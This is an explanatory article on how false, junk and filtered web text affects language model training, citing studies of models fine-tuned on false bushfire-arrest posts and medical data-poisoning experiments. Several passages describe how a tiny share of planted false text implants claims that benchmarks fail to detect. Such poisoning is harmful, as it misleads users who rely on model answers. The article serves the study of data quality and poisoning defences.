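Real misinformation usually comes with a story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police said they had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from requests that did not mention arson. The three runs on false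 posts produced two, five and eight such answers out of 12.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a check that searched for 183 would have passed more than half of the answers.

The researchers varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to find out which one led the model to repeat the story. After training on passages that mentioned arson arrests, the model made the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. It never made the claim after training on passages that gave 183 but mentioned charges instead. Each combination had only 12 answers, but the contrast was the same in all three runs. Correcting the number in a false article would therefore leave most of its effect in place.

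The neutral comparison also prevented an overestimate of the damage from misinformation. The researchers asked the models how many people had faced charges for deliberately lit fires and checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. After training on the false posts, 86 of 96 such checks came out wrong, compared with 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts.

### What broad tests miss

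Developers often judge a model by benchmarks that cover many subjects, and these can miss factual damage completely. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Tian and Rizoiu tested two Qwen3.5 models on it, one trained on false statements about capitals and the other on false statements about the spleen.

| False statements about | Change from the original model | Change from a model trained on true statements |
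|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| The spleen | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

Both models did worse than the original, but training on true statements caused nearly as large a drop. Extra training on a narrow subject often makes a model forget other things. For the capitals, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

An average score over many questions will miss damage that affects only a few of them. If 20 of the 14,042 questions depended on the false statements and the model got all of them wrong, its score would fall by 0.14 points, which is less than the margin of error of about half a point either way in the capital comparison. In the follow-up study by Sutradhar and Roger, the models became far more likely to accept invented rivers and minerals as real, but their scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics also stayed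 within the noise.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8%.

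Even when false text makes up only one token in 100,000, its effect depends on how it compares with other text on the same subject. In a corpus of 300 billion tokens, that share is three million tokens, which is within the range that implanted a claim in *Believe It or Not*, although the two studies used different models and kinds of training. The corpus may contain far fewer than three million tokens of correct text about a rare treatment.

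Checking the models' answers directly worked better than using benchmarks. Alber and colleagues compared the answers with a database of known medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About a fifth of what they flagged was harmless.

### Learning to reason from wrong solutions

Models learn methods as well as facts, and text may not need to be correct to teach a method. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using worked solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from a reasoning model, which writes at length before answering, checks its results and goes back when an approach fails. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 4,600 of these solutions, either intact or altered, and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

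| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |

Averaged over four tests, the model scored 3.2 points lower after training only on solutions with wrong answers than after training on correct ones. Correct solutions had raised the original model's score by 12.1 points, so wrong ones still produced about three quarters of that gain. The 3.2-point difference is uncertain because one test has only 30 problems, and the model solved three fewer of them after training on wrong solutions, which accounts for 2.5 points of it.

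A solution with a wrong final answer can also be mostly right. The reasoning model that wrote it may have set up the problem properly, tried two sensible approaches and made a mistake near the end. Replacing digits is a harsher test, because it puts statements like "1 + 1 = 3" throughout the text. The model trained on the altered text still kept nearly two thirds of the gain when 70% of the digits were random, but it could solve almost nothing when all of them were random.

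The arithmetic of label noise can explain that sudden collapse. If 70% of the digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), about five times as often as each wrong digit, at 7%. When every digit is random, 90% are wrong, which is the limit for ten categories. All ten digits are then equally common, so nothing in the text favours the right one. Qwen had also learned arithmetic long before this training, which must have helped it withstand the milder corruption.

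Changing the order of the reasoning steps did much more harm than moderate errors in their content. When all the steps were shuffled, the model kept less than a sixth of the gain. Training on only the correct final explanation, with the reasoning deleted, left the model worse than before training. At least for this skill, reasoning that contained errors was therefore more useful than a correct explanation with no reasoning.

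*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found an even looser connection between correct steps and correct answers in Transformers trained from scratch on problems whose solution steps a program could verify. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of task. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

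This result can be consistent with the harm from shuffling, because steps that belong to a different problem can still follow a sensible order, which shuffling destroys. The training also had a different purpose in each study. Li and colleagues were changing how an existing model works through a problem, and that model needed usable steps to reach its answer. A small model trained from scratch may learn to reach the answer in a way that does not depend on what its written steps mean.

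### Why the method survives and the fact does not

The same process can explain the results of the experiments with false documents and wrong solutions, even though they seem to conflict. Training strengthens whatever its texts have in common. The wrong solutions contained different mistakes, so the updates from those mistakes largely cancelled out, but every solution reinforced the shared pattern of checking a result and trying another approach. The synthetic documents differed in style, length and setting, but all 40,000 stated the same false claim, so training reinforced it.

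A false fact is also harder for a model to correct than a wrong solution, because no rule gives the right answer. A model that has learned a false claim about an arrest from Facebook posts can correct it only if other texts describe what happened.

False content is therefore a smaller problem for teaching a skill than for teaching facts, but only if its errors are scattered. Krestnikov's models solved fewer problems after training on a coherent false rule than after training on random errors. If the 4,600 wrong solutions had all contained the same algebra mistake, Qwen would probably have learned the mistake along with the method.

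## How much does junk text harm a model?

Junk text and filler contain few claims that could mislead a model, so they harm it differently than false documents do. Part of the harm is wasted training. If half of a corpus is spam, a developer with a fixed budget can train only half as much on the rest. Junk can also interfere with what a model learns from the good text, though studies seem to disagree about how much. In one study, junk cut models' stored knowledge by a factor of 20, while in another, the larger models eventually did best with no filtering.

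Most low-quality text in a web corpus is intelligible. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) compares higher- and lower-quality parts of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and finds that the lower-quality part more often contains templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments of advertising.

### Random facts that crowd out useful ones

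Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers, wrote their biographies from templates, and trained GPT-2-type models on the biographies from scratch. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how much information each person's details contained, about 47.6 bits without the name. Models that had seen each person 1,000 times, in varying words, stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

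The junk in their next experiment was more biographies. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose subjects appeared repeatedly, and seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most twice. The junk biographies were as well written as the useful ones, but a model can't learn a random birthday from so few mentions. Allen-Zhu and Li compare such text to web pages that list the serial numbers of products. They trained the model for eight times as long so that the useful biographies still appeared the full number of times.

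| Other seven eighths of the data | Exposures per useful person | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 100 million people, useful text marked with a special token | 100 | 2 times less |
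| 100 million people, useful text marked with a special token | 300 | The same |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | The same |

At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of about two million people. A twentyfold loss would reduce that to about 100,000. Wasted training time cannot explain the loss, because the model trained on the useful biographies as often as before.

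More exposures reversed much of the loss from junk, though less than the table suggests. Every row is compared with models trained without junk for 100 exposures, and models trained without junk stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100. When models with and without junk both get 1,000 exposures, the loss from junk is therefore about 2.6-fold rather than 1.3-fold.

The repetitive junk did not harm the useful knowledge. A model soon memorizes the biographies of 1,000 people, and after that they produce only weak updates, as a familiar copyright notice does.

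The same special token appeared at the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of its meaning. It probably helped by separating two kinds of text that otherwise looked alike. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could do this in a real corpus.

Good text can also keep a model from learning facts in the rest of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with educational web pages. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters had memorised almost none of them even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when the biographies' share rose above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many people to learn scored close to zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share.

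They explain these jumps by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items that are worth most for the space they use. Let r be the share of biographies in the data. If one more unit of the model's capacity would lower the loss on biographies by v_bio, or the loss on web text by v_web, storing biographies pays off only when

$$r \, v_{\text{bio}} > (1-r)\, v_{\text{web}}$$

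A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so v_web is smaller and biographies become worth storing at a lower share of the training data. Longer training helped much less here than in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, possibly because web text always contains something more valuable for a small model to learn, whereas the model can't retain anything about people who appear only once.

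Gu and colleagues got a model to memorise more biographies by removing some at random, so that the rest appeared more often, or by adding shorter versions. Both changes increase how often each remaining fact appears per token of training.

### Training on the unfiltered web

Filtering removes junk, but it also removes text a model could have learned from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which effect is larger when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five versions of it with widely used filters.

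| Filter | What it removes | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier does not recognise as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that fail any of the tests above or several similar ones | 13% |
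| DCLM-Baseline | Everything that RefinedWeb removes, duplicates, and pages that a quality classifier rates poorly | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, with a separate run for each of many training lengths. They then measured the models' average loss on three collections of cleaner text: ordinary web pages, educational web pages and AI-written text. The unfiltered sample therefore had no advantage from resembling the test text.

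The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little computing power and the best with a lot. The smallest model did worse when trained on it than on four of the five filtered versions, and there was no sign that more training would change that. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version if they were trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss of all, 3.37 nats per token.

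Repetition explains much of this. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered sample 15 times, but the smaller RefinedWeb version about 115 times. By then the model has little left to learn from the clean pages, while it can still learn from some pages in the unfiltered sample.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might be too few for a fair comparison. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Large models trained long enough still did better with the unfiltered sample. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

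### How much computing power it takes

Because 670 million tokens is a tiny sample, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten passes at 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it never did so on the largest sample. The amount of training needed therefore grows faster than the amount of text, and for a small model the unfiltered text may never become the better choice.

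They extended these trends to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. By both estimates, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs, 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times the level projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

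This is a long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample in the experiments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first calculation implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole crawl about 42 times. The models in the experiments were also plain Transformers without post-training.

For now, developers of large models cannot train on all the available text even once, and they still benefit from choosing what to include. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than those trained on a random selection of the same size. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limit.

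### Random strings and shuffled words

To see how bad text could get before it did lasting harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to their unfiltered sample. The first was random sequences of 10,000 made-up words, such as "htb" and "bwdws", and the second was additional web pages with all their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones.

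Both kinds raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. The increase was smaller in larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme gave a lower loss than the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The most extreme mixture was still improving when training stopped.

Shuffled pages can help because they are new pages and still contain some information. Shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together. Random strings contain no such information, but adding a small amount of them still improved the results slightly, perhaps because it made the model less likely to memorise the repeated pages.

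Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similar tolerance in ordinary pretraining. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8 billion tokens of web text, with random tokens added to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Part of this increase arose because the noisy runs included fewer updates on clean text. A 774-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.83 nats with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

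The random tokens hardly affected practical performance either. On four text classification tests, average accuracy with a simple classifier was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow band of tokens instead, accuracy fell to 69.8%, although the loss on clean web text was lower than with evenly spread noise. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so it is weak evidence of damage.

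More seriously, random noise can make training fail, with the loss suddenly rising and staying high. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained each model 20 times from different random starting points. None of the runs on clean text failed, but some runs with random noise did. Failures were more common when the noise came from a few tokens, as it does in computer-generated codes made of digits and letters, than when it came from all 200,000 tokens.

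In these experiments, larger models were more fragile, and depth mattered most. Training a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when only 5% of the data was noise from five tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not use a common technique that keeps deep networks stable, so modern models may fail less often than these rates suggest. Still, Mohri and colleagues' results describe what happens when training succeeds, and random codes in the data can make success less likely.

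### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A model can tolerate so much gibberish because it seldom has to use what it learned from gibberish anywhere else. Ru and colleagues make this precise with the assumption that random noise and ordinary text never share a context, meaning the string of tokens before the one to be predicted. If a share α of the data is noise, the total loss is then

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{clean}}$$

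and each part depends on predictions in different contexts. A sufficiently flexible model can minimise both parts at once. They apply the same reasoning to models that learn several languages, since French text is like noise to the part of a model that predicts English.

Mohri and colleagues draw the general distinction. The distribution of the training data has two factors:

$$P(\text{context},\ \text{next token}) = P(\text{context}) \times P(\text{next token} \mid \text{context})$$

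Random strings mainly change the first factor, because they add contexts that hardly anyone will type into a chatbot and don't change how ordinary sentences continue. A false statement changes the second factor. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" begins with an ordinary context and ends with a wrong answer, and Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough such sentences would learn the wrong capital. They did not test this, but the studies of false capitals in the previous section support their prediction.

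Their results include a small case of the same kind. Adding twice as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones improved the 330-million-parameter model's average loss, but not its loss on the first token of a page. The model has no context at that point to indicate whether the page is shuffled, so the shuffled pages shift its prediction for ordinary pages too.

Model size matters, on this account, because a network needs room to handle good and bad text in separate components. Mohri and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank r, which is roughly the number of separate patterns it can store. Suppose the data come from several kinds of text whose inputs never overlap. The lowest possible error is

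$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{unavoidable noise}$$

where the numbers σⱼ, in descending order, measure how much each pattern matters for the predictions. If the network has room for every pattern, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. If not, it gives up the patterns that matter least to its total error.

When most of the training data is junk, a small model may fail to learn the useful patterns. Suppose seven eighths of the data is junk with one simple pattern, one eighth is useful text with another, and the two patterns are otherwise equally important. A network with room for only one pattern lowers its error most by learning the junk pattern, while a network with room for two learns both. This example reproduces the difference between small and large models, but the explanation came after the results, and Mohri and colleagues did not look for separate components inside their trained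 Transformers.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results also fit this account. Their junk biographies, which had the same form as the useful ones and could be distinguished only by name, did far more harm than random strings. Adding the special token made the contexts differ from the start and removed most of the harm.

### When a filter helps with wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues also worked out when filtering would improve a model's answer to a factual question. They assume that a large, well-trained model answers with a weighted vote of the relevant training texts, which makes it a frequency-matching model for that question. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer. If a filter keeps a share c of the correct text and a share w of the wrong text, it lowers the loss on the right answer by

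$$-\ln\!\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{w}{c}\right)$$

The result is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller share of wrong text than of correct text. The table gives the reduction in nats for three filters.

| Relevant text that is right | Filter keeps wrong text half as often as correct text | Filter ignores accuracy | Filter keeps wrong text twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.288 | 0 | −0.405 |
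| 90% | 0.051 | 0 | −0.095 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0 | −0.010 |

A filter that discards 98% of the pages can therefore leave a model no better informed, or worse informed, if its criterion is unrelated to accuracy. When nearly all the relevant text is already accurate, even a good filter can improve the model only a little.

Mohri and colleagues estimated how often web pages give wrong answers. They took questions from four subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and asked GPT-5-mini whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

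| Subject | Supporting pages (average) | Refuting pages (average) | Refuting share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

Most of the pages they found did neither. If 93% of the relevant text is right, a perfect filter would lower the loss on the right answer by only about 0.07 nats.

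The count is reassuring about these subjects, but it is weak evidence about questions where wrong answers are most likely to be popular. Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with very rare keywords because these made matching pages easier to find, and people seldom spread myths about obscure points of genetics. An average can also hide individual questions on which most pages are wrong. GPT-5-mini made the judgements, so it would count any misconception it shares with the web as support. Mohri and colleagues call the study very brief and accept that a model trained on the full crawl could learn some inaccuracies.

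### Further training on social media posts

Junk seems much more harmful in a study that gave it to models at the end of their training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models already trained as assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content and style, and its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

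For the engagement definition, each set had about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then got the same short instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did on tests of answering school science questions with written reasoning and of finding information in long texts. Two further controls used random posts and C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

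| Further training text | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 93.9% |
| Long posts without reactions | 72.1% | 89.7% |
| Cleaned web pages | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| Random posts | 66.8% | 76.4% |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2% | 71.0% |

Training on the posts lowered the score on science questions from 77.2% to 57.2%, but training on clean web pages instead lowered it about half as much. Continued training of this kind makes a finished assistant worse at reasoning even when the text is good. On long texts, more of the harm came from the posts themselves, since clean web pages lowered the score by less than four points.

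The junk did less damage to the other models. On long texts, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 93.3% after training on the short, popular posts and 94.1% after training on the control posts. Posts classed as junk for their low quality also did less damage than the short, popular posts. They lowered Llama's science score from 76.6% to 67.7%, but when control posts made up a fifth of the training text, Llama scored as high as it did with control posts alone.

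Most of the wrong answers came from the model skipping its reasoning. After training on short, popular posts, Llama gave no reasoning in 74.8% of its wrong answers to the science questions. When Xing and colleagues selected posts for shortness alone, the figure was 29.8%, so length was only part of the cause. They don't know why popularity matters so much, though the popular posts were also angrier and more negative than the control posts. A model trained on thousands of texts that state a conclusion without argument learns to do the same. This fits the results on wrong solutions, where the order of the reasoning steps mattered more than their correctness.

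The size of the updates affected the scores at least as much as the text did. At a tenth of the original learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, the long-text scores were 87.6% after junk and 91.9% after control posts. At ten times the original rate, they fell to 11.6% and 40.3%, so even the control posts badly damaged the model.

Later training repaired only part of the damage. After instruction tuning on nearly five times as many tokens as the junk contained, Llama was still 17.3 percentage points below its original score on the science questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also lost 5 points on a version of the test without written reasoning. Xing and colleagues report no control run at that size, so some of the loss may come from the extra training itself.

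### Why the results differ

The social media study and the experiments on unfiltered web pages differ most in when the models were trained on junk and how concentrated it was. Mohri and colleagues' models saw junk throughout training, mixed with ordinary pages that kept correcting its effects. Xing and colleagues took a finished model and trained it further on junk alone. When they instead replaced 80% of the short, popular posts with control posts, Llama's science score was 71.2%, within a point of its score with control posts alone, and its long-text score was the same. Data that was one-fifth junk therefore did almost no measurable harm in this study either.

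Allen-Zhu and Li's twentyfold drop in stored knowledge is harder to reconcile with Mohri and colleagues' success with unfiltered text, but the two studies measured different things. Mohri and colleagues mostly measured average loss on clean text, which rare facts barely affect, as the penicillin example showed. A model could forget many obscure names and still have a lower average loss, because the extra pages improved its predictions of everything else.

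Both studies also found that the harm shrinks with more training. Ten times as many exposures reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to 1.3, and more passes over the data eventually put the unfiltered sample ahead. But a fact that appears in one document gets 1,000 exposures only if the developer repeats that document 1,000 times, so in an ordinary pretraining run junk probably does the most harm to knowledge of rare facts, such as the name of the ship's second mate.

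## Can data filters tell accurate text from false text?

Mohri and colleagues calculate that a filter improves a model's answer to a factual question only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the correct ones. Developers rarely design filters to do this. Most filters remove pages that are garbled, repetitive or unlike a chosen set of good examples, so they remove false claims only when the claims appear on such pages.

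### From web crawl to training set

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents how developers turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into FineWeb and a smaller, stricter collection, FineWeb-Edu.

| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract the main text, block adult sites, keep English pages, apply basic quality and repetition rules | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
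| Apply further rules on boilerplate, punctuation, repeated lines and short lines | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Keep pages that a classifier rates as educational | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

To find near-duplicates, a program breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and reduces them to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. If two pages have a share s of their sequences in common, any one of the numbers matches with probability s. The program treats the pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

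$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

The chance that deduplication matches two pages is about 5% if they share half their sequences, 77% if they share three quarters, and almost 100% if they share nine tenths. Deduplication therefore reduces a press release on a thousand websites to about one copy per snapshot, whether or not it is accurate, but keeps all thousand versions of a false story that a thousand people tell in their own words.

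Removing duplicates across all the snapshots, instead of within each one, made the data worse. It deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. In one snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was less useful for training than the deleted text, and it included more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that reappear in many crawls seem to be better than average.

The later rules mostly concern layout. One removes any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. It would remove the nurse's unpunctuated note with the correct dose but keep the polished article about a battle that never took place.

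### What the classifiers recognise

For the last step, the developers had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept the pages it scored at least 3. On pages it had not seen, the small model had an F1 score of 82%, which counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, so repeating one of Llama's mistakes counts as correct.

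DCLM-Baseline, the filter that kept only 2.1% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' comparison, uses a classifier that learned from examples instead of ratings. According to *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), the classifier separates ordinary web text from two kinds of good example: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

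Clear explanations of school subjects may well be more accurate than the average web page. But both classifiers would also favour a clear explanation of a mistaken idea. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) warns that its own, similar filter does not verify facts and may keep misinformation.

Educational filtering improves test scores. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 33% on MMLU with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu, its educationally filtered subset. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 46% and 57%. The filter also changes the mix of topics, favouring education, history and politics over business, law, entertainment and travel. The filtered data therefore contains fewer texts that could confirm or correct a claim about company law.

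### Rewording a rejected page

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much presentation affects such classifiers. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they used, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 3.

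Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learn from. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria as a Llama model, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. Hugging Face also warns in the model card for its *FineWeb-Edu classifier* that the classifier may give text a high score because it looks academic.

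Rewording would help a false page pass a filter as much as it would help an accurate one. If a page credits Pasteur with discovering penicillin, a Wikipedia-style version with the same error can pass a filter that rejected the original.

### Higher scores without a better match to good text

Developers often assume that a quality classifier selects web pages similar to its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, found that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

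$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is among the good examples and in the web crawl. Suppose science articles make up 20% of both collections, while worked exam answers make up 2% of the good examples and 0.02% of the crawl. The science articles score 0.5 and the exam answers 0.99. A strict filter keeps the exam answers and drops the science articles, although the good examples contain ten times as many science articles.

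Accuracy affects this score only if accurate pages make up a larger share of the good examples than of the other examples, and the classifier can recognise them from their text. If a page is false because a single name was changed, the classifier has almost no evidence of the error.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected from a large web dataset, using several collections of good examples and filters of varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But as the filters became stricter, the loss on the good examples first fell and then rose, except when those examples were the ARC questions themselves. With two of the collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

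To explain this, they divided one collection of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss kept falling only on the highest-scoring groups, which were the least like ordinary web text and the most like the test questions. The loss on the lowest-scoring groups rose sharply. The classifier had in effect filtered the good examples too, which made the selection better for the tests.

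They also checked whether the classifier's scores behave like a scale of quality. If so, training on better text should help a model predict worse text too, because better text is easier to learn from. This mostly happened when they made worse text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not consistently with text that the classifier had ranked. They conclude that these filters are useful for removing bad pages, but that the scores mainly reflect how well a selection suits common tests.

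### Leaked test questions

Some of the improvement may come from text that resembles the tests too closely. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, into 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a mathematics test, in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps only the top 5% makes them about 20 times as common in the training data.

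They also found exact copies of 1% of MMLU questions in the data for the first generation of the open OLMo model, and of 24% in the data for the second generation, which included text selected with the DCLM classifier. Some of the matches are meaningless, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. Still, the increase is consistent with the ranking experiment.

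For their Gaperon models, Godey and colleagues built a classifier that rates general quality instead of educational value, and it did not rank test questions near the top. The resulting models wrote well, judging by a larger Llama model that tended to prefer their continuations of French and English texts to those of similar models. But the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon scored 52% on MMLU, compared with 63% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. These models also differ in many other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

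Godey and colleagues then deliberately trained a version of Gaperon on test questions, and its MMLU score rose to 65%. Its score on a medical test outside the leaked material also rose, by up to 17 points. Training on questions and answers can therefore improve more than recall of those particular questions, but it makes benchmark scores an unreliable guide to whether a filter has selected more accurate text.

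### AI-written pages in the crawl

Filters that respond to presentation are a growing problem because much of the web now has a polished style that takes almost no effort to produce. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl with two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

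The estimate measures how common such text is, and AI-edited text can be accurate. But when facts are missing from a model's training text, its output can contain false ones in their place. That output has low perplexity, so neither a perplexity filter nor a rule about layout is likely to catch these errors. Quality classifiers may even score AI text higher. A language model wrote the Wikipedia-style versions that scored higher in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test, and one of the DCLM classifier's two sets of good examples is AI-written.

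These errors do more harm when they are consistent. Scattered guesses, such as different wrong dates for the same person's birthday, mostly cancel out in training. But if a model has learned a popular misconception, thousands of websites that use the model may repeat that misconception in different words. Near-duplicate removal would leave most of those pages in place.

AI text is less common on websites that many others link to. It appears on an estimated 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central group, typically small businesses and personal sites. A curator could limit AI text by filtering out less central sites, but would also lose accurate pages, such as a descendant's post that correctly names a ship's second mate.

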